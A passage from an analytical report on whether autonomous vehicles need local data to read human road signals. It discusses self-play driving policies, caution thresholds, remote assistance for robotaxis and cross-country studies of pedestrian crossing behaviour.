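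Wayve calls this zero-shot driving, meaning that it did not fine-tune the model for a particular city before driving there, but the model may already have learned from recordings of that city's drivers. Wayve had a small amount of data from carmakers and other partners for 47% of the first 90 cities before driving in them. Only the 14% without any earlier data were strictly zero-shot, and even those may resemble a neighbouring city that was in the data.

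EV Magazine reports that the model performed three times better on its first drives in Germany than on its first drives in the United States. By the time it drove in Germany, it had trained on both British and American recordings. Some of the difference may be because driving on the right was new to the model in the United States but not in Germany.

Local data was still useful in every new country for which Wayve reported results. The model required 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, to perform about as well in the United States as it did in Britain. It drove in Japan on its first day there, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025), but the company kept collecting recordings. EVMagz reports that Japanese data made up only 2% of the next model's training data, and that performance rose by up to 275% in Japan and 150% in Britain. A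 small share of local data may therefore improve performance considerably, although neither article defines how performance was measured.

Wayve's results are good evidence that a company doesn't need to start again in each city. They are weaker evidence that the company can do without local people, because its model learned from people in dozens of countries. If the model can identify Mexico from the signs and number plates, and its data includes Mexican drivers flashing their headlights at bridges, it could respond correctly in a Mexican town it has never seen, but it would have learned the convention from local drivers in a different town.

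### What NOMAD's vehicles can observe

NOMAD tests this view most directly because it uses no local demonstrations. Whether its results apply to unspoken signals depends on what its vehicles can observe.

At each step, a vehicle receives 2,984 numbers. Six describe the vehicle itself, including its speed and goal, 378 describe up to 63 nearby vehicles, and 2,600 describe pieces of the road. Wang and colleagues list no input for pedestrians, gaze, gestures, headlights or horns. The program that creates the practice scenes adds moving and parked vehicles but no pedestrians, although a typical piece of the Singapore map has 19 pedestrian crossings.

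With these inputs, neither NOMAD nor the policy that learned from Singaporean drivers could detect a wave, even if drivers there waved constantly. If one of those drivers stopped because a pedestrian raised a hand, the training data would show a car stopping for no apparent reason. The small gap between the two policies therefore can't show that local demonstrations add little to the reading of signals.

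NOMAD's inputs include other vehicles' movements, so it could in principle learn implicit signals between vehicles, such as a car braking early to let it in. But the realism score suggests that training did little to improve how the policy interacts with other vehicles. In Singapore, the policy's score for keeping to the road rose from about 0.55 to 0.87 during training, while its score for interactions with other vehicles stayed roughly level. Its score for speed and acceleration fell from 0.51 to 0.42, which is a concern if people judge a vehicle's intentions by how it slows down.

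Few of the test scenes required much negotiation. The typical scene had three vehicles, and half the vehicles were stationary at the start. All the Singapore recordings came from a single district, so the experiment can't show how the policy would perform elsewhere in the city. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their realism score doesn't directly measure signalling, horn use or courtesy gestures, and that local conventions are hard to capture from a map alone.

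### Why copies can agree on the wrong convention

Adding headlights to the simulator wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose two of NOMAD's vehicles could flash at each other at the one-lane bridge. As long as every copy gave the flash the same meaning, both would get across and each would earn 1.0. The reward would be the same whichever meaning they shared, so training wouldn't favor either convention.

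The difference appears only when a vehicle meets a local driver who uses the other convention. The vehicle then either crashes and loses 0.75 or waits until time runs out and earns nothing, despite its perfect score in self-play.

Two towns could have the same map, speed limits, traffic density and laws, but drivers who use headlight flashes in opposite ways. NOMAD would receive identical inputs for both towns, so it would produce the same policy for each, apart from chance differences between training runs like those that decided which side of the road Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents drove on. An agent following that policy would misread drivers in at least one of the towns.

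NOMAD's penalty pulls the policy toward the conventions of human drivers in Boston. If Singaporean drivers usually give way where Bostonians push ahead, the penalty discourages the policy from learning the local habit, and nothing in the reward encourages the policy to learn it.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their policies had settled on private conventions. They trained five versions separately and put vehicles from different versions on the same roads. The success rate was the same as among copies of a single version, at 94.3% in both cases for the most successful set. The team attributes this to the human driving that all the versions started from. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the versions shared the habits of Boston drivers, and none was tested with drivers from Singapore.

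They came closer to that in another test, where every vehicle except one followed the path of a real driver in Singapore. NOMAD still did much better than the unadapted policy, but its success rate was lower than in self-play. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of its merges had relied on other vehicles making room. The replayed vehicles couldn't respond to anything, though, which may explain more of the drop than Singaporean driving habits do.

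*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a driving policy trained through self-play, without any human driving data, on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use it. They set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and another coming from a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the vehicle on the main road gave way, although it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

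The copies had found a way to share the junction that worked among themselves but had almost nothing to do with the rule on the map. A vehicle that pulled out of a Tartu side road in this way would be relying on human drivers to give up their priority. The experiment did not reward vehicles for obeying the rule. Adding such a reward is the obvious remedy, but a written rule is not always easy to turn into a reward, and Sisask and colleagues report that they have not yet found a general way to compute whether a vehicle has yielded at a stop line.

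The simulator included pedestrians, but they walked along fixed paths whatever the vehicles did. When a pedestrian was walking over a crossing, the policy stopped in 14% of cases, drove across in front in 15%, and passed behind in 71%. Passing behind works well if the pedestrian keeps walking at the same pace. But a real pedestrian who sees a car approaching without stopping may hesitate or step back, possibly into its path. The policy couldn't learn this, because the pedestrians in training never reacted to vehicles.

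Researchers have tried changing self-play so that agents avoid arbitrary conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of two robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Agents trained together may all learn to swerve right, and would then collide with one that swerves left. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that uses known symmetries in a problem to steer agents away from such choices. Agents trained this way scored higher with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi and, in preliminary tests, with people.

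Since swerving left and swerving right are mirror images, a robot trained this way would presumably slow down. The equivalent at the bridge would be to ignore the flash and use something less arbitrary, such as who arrived first. That might be sensible, but the vehicle would not be learning the local convention. The method also doesn't always work. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a test based on a cooperative cooking game, agents trained by self-play signalled to each other by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unfamiliar partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Other-play improved the scores in most kitchens but left them far below those of agents that had trained together.

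A small amount of human driving data can correct some of the habits that policies learn in self-play. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on about 60 years of simulated driving, with a penalty similar to NOMAD's. They varied how much human driving the anchor policy had learned from, and tested the results among vehicles that replayed the paths of real drivers from the same American dataset. The policy caused a collision in 2.1% of runs with no human data and in 0.7% with 30 minutes of it. Using 30 hours brought no further improvement.

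This weakens the case for doing without local recordings, since half an hour of driving is easy to record. But the vehicles also left the road more often, in 1.4% of runs instead of 0.6%, and the share that reached their goal without mishap stayed at about 97%. Lee and colleagues rarely saw headlight flashes, so half an hour of recordings would probably contain none. It could teach a vehicle how much room local drivers leave each other, but not what they mean by a signal they seldom use.

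## The view that agents should act cautiously on human signals

The cautious view holds that a vehicle should treat every wave, nod and flash of headlights as a clue that may be wrong, and always keep a safe response available. If it has never learned what a rare signal means, it can avoid relying on it. This approach would work from the first day in a new city, without recordings of local people. It would also protect the vehicle from anyone who flashes their headlights to cause a crash.

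### How sure a vehicle must be before it goes

Suppose a driver waves at a junction, and the vehicle's software takes the wave to mean "you go". Let p be the probability that it is right. If the vehicle enters the junction and the driver meant something else, the cost is C, an average over a few crashes and many cases of hard braking. If the vehicle waits when the driver really was yielding, the cost is D, a short delay. Going has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and waiting has one of pD, so the vehicle should go only if

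p > C/(C + D).

With C = 10,000 and D = 1, the threshold is about 0.9999. A gesture reader that is right 99% of the time should therefore wait, because the average loss from going would be 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, and the average loss from waiting would be only 0.99. If the delay is ten seconds, C equals about 28 hours of delay, which is low for an average that includes deaths and serious injuries.

The height of this threshold is the best argument for caution. Learning the local convention might raise the reader's accuracy from 50% to 99%, but the vehicle should wait in either case. Accuracy above 99.99% would change the decision, but a developer would struggle to prove it. Even if the reader made no mistakes in testing, the developer would need about 30,000 test gestures to be 95% confident that it was wrong less than once in 10,000. At the 6% rate of pedestrian gestures that Lee and colleagues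 observed, collecting that many would take about half a million encounters in each place.

The vehicle doesn't have to wait for ever, because it can look for other evidence. If the signal makes it 99% sure that the driver is yielding, the odds are 99 to 1, and the threshold is 10,000 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the vehicle could go after seeing something about 101 times more likely if the driver is yielding than if he isn't. The car staying still for several seconds might be enough, and a stationary car looks the same in Mexico as in Britain. But this works only if the signal and the stop are independent clues. A driver who has stopped to wave at a friend produces both without yielding to anyone.

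The costs also depend on the situation and on what the vehicle does next. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| What the vehicle is considering | C | D | Required p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through | 10,000 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Driving through, with 20 cars queuing behind | 10,000 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Creeping forward, ready to stop | 10 | 1 | 90.9% |
| Driving through, with an ambulance behind | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90.9% |

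The 99% reader is good enough for creeping forward. It also passes the test when an ambulance is behind the vehicle, but there the rule would accept up to a 9% chance of a wrongful entry, a risk few people would want a vehicle to take. The vehicle would do better to look for an action that does less harm if the reading is wrong, such as pulling aside to let the ambulance past.

### Slowing down, creeping forward and stopping

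Slowing down gives the vehicle more time to watch and makes a mistake less harmful. Halving its speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

Creeping forward can draw out a clearer response. A driver who meant to yield will stay where he is, and one who didn't will probably move or sound his horn. Something similar happened on a Californian freeway on November 6, 2026, when patrol cars were holding back traffic while officers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the stopped lane. It got a clear answer without a collision, though most human drivers would have understood what the officers intended without testing it.

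If the doubt remains, the vehicle can stop and wait, or ask a person for help.

### Asking a remote human

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle operators about their remote assistance staff. The operators described broadly similar systems, in which the vehicle's software requests help, a person gives advice, and the software follows it only if it determines that doing so is safe. When one of Aurora's driverless trucks gets no answer, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

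Motional explains in its letter that its vehicle comes to a safe stop and sends the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant can approve it or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get around a blocked pick-up area. In 2022, about 90% of these requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6% do now, because the software has become better at avoiding them. Tesla goes further than the others by letting its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. They can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving.

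Waymo's cars ask for help in ambiguous situations, even when the software could confidently proceed. The company says the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", and adds in its letter that the software resolves most of its questions before anyone replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* criticizes all seven companies for not disclosing how often their vehicles get human help. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a robotaxi's good judgement comes from people. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and its human assistant are safe enough together.

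According to the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and asked an assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The car was already stopped, which was the safe option, and drove on because the answer was wrong. If a vehicle relies on an assistant's word alone, the assistant has to meet the same 99.99% threshold as the software.

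Remote help doesn't remove the need for local knowledge either. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. The company trains them in local road rules, but those rules wouldn't help an assistant interpret a headlight flash in London. Waymo plans to use a mix of local and international assistants as it expands.

### Blocked streets and emergency vehicles

One car waiting on a quiet street causes little disruption, but many cars waiting at once can worsen congestion. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also sent requests for an assistant to confirm that they could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to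 the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of "an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller.

The cars all needed help at the same time, so the usual number of assistants wasn't enough. If 3,000 cars requested help at once and 70 assistants took 30 seconds over each request, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. The outage also hit mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake or fire. An analysis by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some stalled cars were blocking one another. Clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed "more decisively".

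*Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) describes New York Times reporting that robotaxis blocked junctions in San Francisco after the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, and that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. More than 100,000 people were at the waterfront, so there would have been long delays anyway.

Stopped cars can also get in the way of ambulances. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) quotes an official who said that the blockage was brief and had no significant effect on patient care. But in July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. The incidents in its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* include blocked ambulances and fire crews, and vehicles that drove straight into emergency scenes. More caution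 might have kept vehicles out of those scenes, but the blockages show that stopping isn't safe everywhere. Stopping is also unsafe when a police officer is waving the vehicle through a junction. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that this situation was part of the reason for the company's November 2026 recall.

### Pedestrians who learn that the car will stop

A pedestrian who wants to cross in front of a car faces the same decision as the vehicle at the junction. She should step out only if the probability that the car will yield is above C/(C + D), where C is now the harm to her of being hit. With the same numbers, she should wait for a driver who yields 99% of the time, but she can step out in front of a vehicle that always yields.

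*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles as a game of chicken, in which each player wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. According to UC Santa Cruz, the model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity" in front of risk-averse automated vehicles. Millard-Ball expects this to slow the vehicles down in cities and make people less keen to adopt them, but also to help neighbourhoods become more pedestrian-oriented.

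The prediction depends on people knowing which cars are automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that while automated and human-driven cars share the road, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart still has reason to wait. Marker lamps on automated cars would remove that uncertainty.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a possible remedy with a real vehicle. Its model divides the approach into turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to go fast or slow, and if they reach the crossing point together, both receive a penalty. The model works backward from the crossing point to find each player's best strategy. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but never certain to. The small remaining chance that the vehicle won't yield gives the pedestrian a reason to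 let it pass sometimes.

Each of 27 people crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. The model matched people's behaviour best with a collision penalty worth only three seconds of their time, though avoiding a real collision should be worth vastly more. Participants had little to fear, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, they had to take tiny steps, and a safety operator sat on board.

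The operator made three emergency stops. All the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three is a small number, but these incidents are what Millard-Ball's argument predicts when people know that something will stop the car.

A deliberate risk of hitting people would be hard to defend on a public road. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle could instead occasionally come uncomfortably close. But if people would give up only three seconds to avoid this, the vehicle would have to refuse to yield fairly often. When waiting delays a pedestrian by one second, the simple formula gives a threshold of 3/(3 + 1), so she would step out unless the vehicle refused to yield at least a quarter of the time.

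Operators have already moved away from always yielding. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in late 2024 a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't stop for him at a marked crosswalk. By June 2025, some Waymos were starting to roll before a pedestrian had quite cleared the road (SFist, *It's Not Your Imagination*, 2025).

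*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, as saying that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo caught him off guard by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Ludwick's account supports the claim that excessive caution causes problems, but he was talking about traffic in general, not about pedestrians taking advantage of cautious cars.

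### Caution is also a signal

The decision rule doesn't account for how people react when an agent waits. Caution can create the conflict it was meant to avoid, because people take a slowing car as an offer to let them go. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a pedestrian who decides whether to cross and a car that then either brakes or keeps going. Because the automated cars tended to slow near pedestrians, the simulation produced more cases in which someone crossed while the car kept going.

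In *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a virtual-reality experiment based on small Korean streets, participants said they crossed rather slowly when the automated car stopped quickly. Some doubted it would yield because they couldn't see a driver, and one waved to make sure.

How people read caution may also depend on where they are, as it does for British and German drivers on a slip road. When a car slows down, a pedestrian in Athens might walk straight out, while one in Munich might stop at the kerb. An autonomous car would then need local knowledge to predict how people will interpret its caution, even if it ignored their gestures.

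Defenders of caution can reply that the vehicle should do what people are likely to think it is doing. Once it has slowed enough for a pedestrian to think it is yielding, it should stop and stay there until she has crossed or clearly decided not to. If she misread it, her mistake then causes a delay of a few seconds instead of an injury. The vehicle will wait longer and be easier to exploit, but a city might accept some of that in return for streets that are easier to cross. The vehicle can also wait before a junction instead of inside it, and leave room for an ambulance.

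Local learning is still useful, because creeping forward requires much less certainty than driving through. At a one-lane bridge, a car that had learned the British convention could start to creep when the other driver flashed their headlights, while one that hadn't would have to wait until the other car had clearly stopped.

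## How far crossing and signalling differ between countries

How much a vehicle has to learn in a new country depends on how differently people behave there. A vehicle whose movements are easy to read should need little local training if pedestrians in Tokyo, Strasbourg and Mexico City all interpret a braking car the same way and seldom wave at it. If a headlight flash or a wave means opposite things in different cities, someone has to find out what it means in each one. Researchers have often compared pedestrians across countries, but they have mostly measured how careful people are, and we can learn little from that about what their signals mean.

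### Frequency, meaning and risk

People in two towns may give a signal the same meaning but use it more often in one than in the other. Suppose a raised hand always means "please stop", and half the people standing at the kerb want to cross. In one town 60% of those who want to cross raise a hand, and in the other only 6% do. The chance that someone with their hands down wants to cross is then 29% in the first town and 48% in the second. A vehicle trained in the first town would interpret raised hands correctly in the second, but it would underestimate how many people with their hands down wanted to cross.

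Towns may also differ in how much risk people accept. A pedestrian who steps out when a car is six seconds away accepts a smaller gap than one who waits for ten seconds, but both are sending the same message. Developers can correct for differences in frequency or risk by adjusting numbers in a model they already have. When the meaning differs, as at the one-lane bridge, the agent has to respond to the same signal in the opposite way.

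### Gaps, waiting and zebra crossings in Japan and Germany

In Hell and colleagues' review, pedestrians needed a gap in traffic of 16 seconds to cross in Japan and 5 to 6 seconds in Germany, but these figures come from separate studies on different roads. The Japanese study also covered France, where pedestrians needed 9 seconds. Within Japan, women needed 19 seconds and men 11, a larger difference than the one between Japan and France. The French figure is at least three seconds longer than the German ones, which casts doubt on the review's use of French pedestrians as a substitute for Germans.

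Several of the same researchers then ran one experiment in both countries. For *Cross-Cultural Behavior Analysis of Street-Crossing Pedestrians in Japan and Germany*, Sprenger, Hell and colleagues recruited 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across a virtual street 4.8 metres wide while cars approached from both directions at 30 km/h. The team mirrored the street for Japan, where traffic keeps left, and adjusted the faces and bodies of the virtual pedestrians, but changed very little else. Each participant made 60 crossings, 15 of them alone, 15 near a zebra crossing and 30 alongside virtual pedestrians.

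The last column of the table, derived from the published averages and spreads, gives the chance that a random participant from Tokyo had a higher value than a random participant from Saarbrücken, so 50% would mean no difference.

| Measure | Saarbrücken | Tokyo | Chance that Tokyo is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap accepted | 5.94 s | 6.11 s | 61% |
| Walking speed on the road | 1.43 m/s | 1.51 m/s | 62% |
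| Gap rejected | 4.07 s | 4.80 s | 73% |
| Wait before crossing alone (median) | 10.2 s | 14.1 s | 77% |
| Wait at the zebra crossing | 2.95 s | 4.55 s | 84% |

The accepted gaps differed by only 0.17 seconds, the time a car at 30 km/h takes to travel 1.4 metres. Waiting times differed much more, and a vehicle could easily misjudge them. For example, it might expect a pedestrian who wants to use a zebra crossing to step out within four seconds of reaching it. If waiting times follow a normal distribution, it would be right about roughly 80% of the participants in Saarbrücken and 30% of those in Tokyo.

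The experiment probably understates the difference in the gaps people accept. The cars were never more than 8.5 seconds apart, so nobody could wait for a 16-second gap. In Tokyo, 23 participants failed to finish crossings within the 60-second limit, compared with one in Saarbrücken, and crossings that never happened are left out of the average gap. However, the Tokyo participants were about ten years older, and a company had recruited them from the general population, while the Germans came from a university. Sprenger and colleagues say earlier research gives no reason to expect age to matter within this range. But students may be more comfortable in a headset, which could explain some of the Germans' shorter waits.

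Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, also describe the Japanese pedestrians as more cautious, but they analysed the same 120 people, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the result.

The two groups also differed in how they used a zebra crossing about six metres from where they started, and caution doesn't explain the difference. In Tokyo, 16 people always used the crossing and 12 never did, while in Saarbrücken seven always did and seven never did. The Germans often drifted toward the crossing and cut the corner. People in Tokyo were more likely either to use the crossing properly or to ignore it, wait for a gap and walk straight across, even when that took longer. When the team grouped the paths by shape, these two routes made up 46% of the Tokyo trials and 18% of the Saarbrücken ones. A vehicle trained on pedestrians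 in Saarbrücken might therefore predict that a man standing still six metres from a zebra crossing in Tokyo won't cross, when he is waiting for a gap.

### Red lights in Nagoya and Strasbourg

Pelé and colleagues filmed pedestrians at four signalled crossings in Nagoya and three in Strasbourg. *Longitudinal Effects of External Communication of Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Kornmüller and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that, in both cities, fewer people crossed on red when more people were waiting. Hell and colleagues report that the presence of others cut red-light crossing by up to 70% in Japan and by 37% in France. They also report that pedestrians in Japan began a crossing on red in 1.5% of cases, compared with 55% in France, and were half as likely as those in France to follow someone else who did.

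A difference of that size matters to a vehicle approaching a green light, which has to estimate how likely someone is to step out. But the difference concerns obedience and risk, and doesn't show that stepping off the kerb means something different in France than in Japan.

The difference between Japan and Germany may not be cultural either. Crossing on red can bring a fine of about €160 in Japan, and possibly criminal charges, whereas in Germany the fine is €5 to €10. Japanese pedestrian signals have a flashing green phase and often a countdown, which are absent or rare in Germany. Hell and colleagues argue that fines and countdowns have only a minor effect on compliance. But violation rates in the German studies they reviewed ranged from 5.8% to 39%, and the lowest of these falls within the Japanese range of 2% to 7%.

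### What people report about themselves

For *Cross-cultural differences in pedestrian behaviors in relation to values*, Solmazer, Azık and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 813 pedestrians in Estonia, Greece, Kosovo, Russia and Turkey. Turkish and Russian respondents reported lapses and aggressive behaviour more often than the other three groups. Yet Turkish respondents, like Estonians, reported positive behaviour more often than Kosovars, so the countries can't be ranked on a single scale from considerate to reckless.

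The samples ranged from 112 people in Kosovo to 249 in Greece. Respondents may differ in how readily they admit to breaking rules as well as in how often they break them. The questionnaire measures how often people say they break rules, but a vehicle can't learn from it what they mean by a gesture.

### Eye contact in Tokyo and raised hands in Los Angeles

The most direct comparison of signals covers only five pedestrians in Tokyo and five in Los Angeles. In *Research on Communication Analysis between Vehicles and Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, Bamba and Misaki (2024) used software to locate each person's head, hands and feet in every frame of footage. They counted large sideways head movements as eye contact and large vertical hand movements as hand-raising. By these measures, four people in Tokyo and two in Los Angeles made eye contact, while three in Tokyo and all five in Los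 Angeles raised a hand.

With so few people, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time. A turned head may also mean only that someone was checking the road. And the American footage came from two YouTube videos with "Crosswalk Sting" in their titles. In such operations, police in plain clothes usually cross the road to catch drivers who don't stop, so some of the people who raised a hand may have been officers making sure drivers had seen them.

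Bamba and Misaki also asked 21 people in Japan and 10 in the United States what they would do if they wanted to cross with a car nearby. Nineteen of the 21 in Japan chose eye contact, and six of the 10 Americans chose a hand gesture. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large, but ten people are too few to represent a country, and what people say they would do may not match what they do at the kerb. Neither the footage nor the survey shows how often Americans raise a hand on an ordinary street, since the researchers picked scenes in which a car had slowed or stopped.

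They also asked people to explain their choices, which few other researchers have done. People in Japan said they looked at the driver to confirm that the car was going to stop. An American who chose eye contact wanted to make sure that drivers "knew you were there". If these answers are typical, a vehicle in Tokyo should respond to a pedestrian's look by slowing clearly, while a vehicle in Los Angeles should take the look as a warning that she may be about to step out.

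That would be a difference in meaning, but only four Americans chose eye contact, and the survey did not ask drivers how they would interpret the look. Bamba and Misaki suggest that pedestrians in Japan treat the driver as having authority over the road, while American pedestrians claim that authority for themselves. Japanese law requires drivers to yield at zebra crossings, so if they are right, people there have learned to expect something different from what the law says.

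### Structured and unstructured traffic

*Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Across Cultures* (Ranasinghe, Schneegass and colleagues, 2020) describes a sharper contrast, between Germany and Sri Lanka. In Germany, traffic mostly keeps to lanes, signals and marked crossings. In Sri Lanka, according to the paper, pedestrians cross wherever they can, often against a red signal, and expect drivers to slow down and steer around them. Drivers use a pedestrian's posture and behaviour to predict what they will do.

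If this is accurate, stepping into moving traffic means different things in Sri Lanka and Germany. A Sri Lankan driver would take it as a routine request to make room, and a German driver might take it as an emergency. An automated vehicle trained in Germany could then stop for every pedestrian in Kandy, when people there expect it to slow a little and pass behind them.

However, the paper is a research plan. The researchers chose Germany and Sri Lanka partly because they come from those countries. They propose three studies for both: one with a hidden driver, one with an ordinary car carrying a camera, and one in which local people design displays. The paper gives no results, although Colley and colleagues later describe the filming as if it had taken place.

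The paper also suggests that "unstructured" is too simple a label. It cites research from the suburbs of Colombo which found that pedestrians assume marked crossings are safe and step out without checking the traffic or giving drivers any signal. In 2012, 110 pedestrians died on crossings in Sri Lanka. People who negotiate by posture in open traffic may therefore give no signal at a marked crossing a few metres away.

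### Cars that look driverless in three countries

Hidden-driver studies are useful for comparing countries because researchers can run much the same test in each. After the Stanford experiment, researchers used the method in Mexico and then in the Netherlands. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (Li, Currano and colleagues, 2020) compares observations of 130 Dutch pedestrians with the earlier American and Mexican data.

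When the car seemed to have no driver, the Dutch pedestrians looked at it for longer in groups than on their own, whereas with a normal car groups looked for less time. Ranasinghe and colleagues, who describe the Dutch–American comparison, report that people also took longer to cross when they were in a group or when the car looked driverless. These effects come from being in a group and from the car seeming driverless, and they don't depend on nationality.

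The Mexican study found that pedestrians responded differently to a driverless car in two cities. In Mexico City, they tended to keep their pace and cross in front of it, while in Colima, a smaller city near the coast, they more often stopped first. If the researchers had visited only one of these cities, they could have mistaken a local habit for a national one.

The American and Mexican data came from earlier studies, so the sites and dates differed as well as the countries. Li and colleagues also tried the method as an online video with 101 people, but fewer of them believed that the car was driving itself. This is a problem for anyone hoping to compare many countries cheaply online.

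### Dashcam videos from 233 countries

In *Pedestrian Planet*, Alam, Martens and Bazilinskyy (2025) of Eindhoven University of Technology addressed the problem of small samples by analysing 4,122 hours of YouTube dashcam video from 233 countries and territories. Their software tracked each person and recorded a crossing when someone moved from one side of the centre of the picture to the other. It estimated distances by assuming that people were the average height for their country.

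Worldwide, pedestrians stood still for an average of 3.18 seconds before crossing and then walked at 1.20 metres per second. Qatar had the longest average wait, at 6.44 seconds, and China had the fastest walkers, at 1.69 metres per second. Bangladesh and the Netherlands had almost the same wait, at 3.42 and 3.40 seconds, although their roads are very different.

Pedestrians in two countries can wait equally long on average but cross differently. In an earlier draft, Alam and colleagues also found a match in average waits between Belgium and India. They suggested that Belgians can start soon because they have clear priority at crossings, while Indians look for a gap and may speed up or pause halfway. A vehicle that relied only on the average wait would predict the same behaviour in both countries.

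The results are also sensitive to method. The draft excluded speeds above 1.42 metres per second, to remove skateboarders and cyclists, and ranked San Marino fastest at 1.14. The published version used more video and raised the limit to 2.5. Its average for China, 1.69, would have been impossible under the old limit. The published correlations are also weak. The correlation between walking speed and a country's rate of road deaths is 0.18, so either accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other.

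The underlying collection has grown quickly. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it held 36,204 hours of video from 10,538 places. But 1% of the places supply 69% of the hours, and more than half of the places have only one segment of video. Africa accounts for 3% of the total and the United States for 29%.

For research on signals, the choice of footage matters more than the amount. The curators wanted routine driving, so they left out near misses, confrontations and police stops, which are probably when people are most likely to wave, honk or flash their headlights. The automatic labels cover people, vehicles and traffic lights, but not hands or headlights. Other researchers could add the missing labels, since the collection identifies each video and many segments are long enough to show what happened after a signal.

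### Law, road layout and the choice of street

Most of these comparisons are between places that differ in their laws and streets as well as their people. To prepare questions for their test of language models, Ma and colleagues set out what drivers in six countries should do at a crossing without lights. In Britain, drivers should slow down early, before anyone steps out. In the United States, they should yield to someone who intends to cross and stop once that person enters the crossing, but enforcement varies by state and behaviour varies by city. Indian law also gives pedestrians priority, but drivers often ignore it.

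The law can therefore change what an implicit signal means. A woman standing at a British zebra crossing may be waiting for the car to stop, as it should, while a woman standing the same way in India may be waiting for it to pass. A vehicle must respond to them differently, but it could learn much of this from the traffic code and how often local drivers obey it, without studying anyone's gestures.

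Road design can have a larger effect than nationality. Hell and colleagues cite research on Japanese crossings without signals, where people walked at 2.4 metres per second without a refuge island and at 1.5 with one. That difference is more than ten times the one between Tokyo and Saarbrücken in the virtual street. They also mention that Japanese pavements often seem to have guardrails, chains or bushes, which would affect where people can cross, but they found no data on this. The contrast between Munich's zebra crossing and the city's other sites shows the same effect on drivers.

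Some differences remain when the street is the same. In the virtual-reality experiment, participants in both countries faced the same road, the same cars and very similar laws, but those in Tokyo still waited longer. The difference must therefore come from the participants themselves. Those in Tokyo may dislike risk more in general, or they may have learned on local roads to expect, for example, that drivers often fail to stop at zebra crossings. If they learned to wait this way, they might wait less once they had met enough vehicles that always stopped.

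### National culture scores

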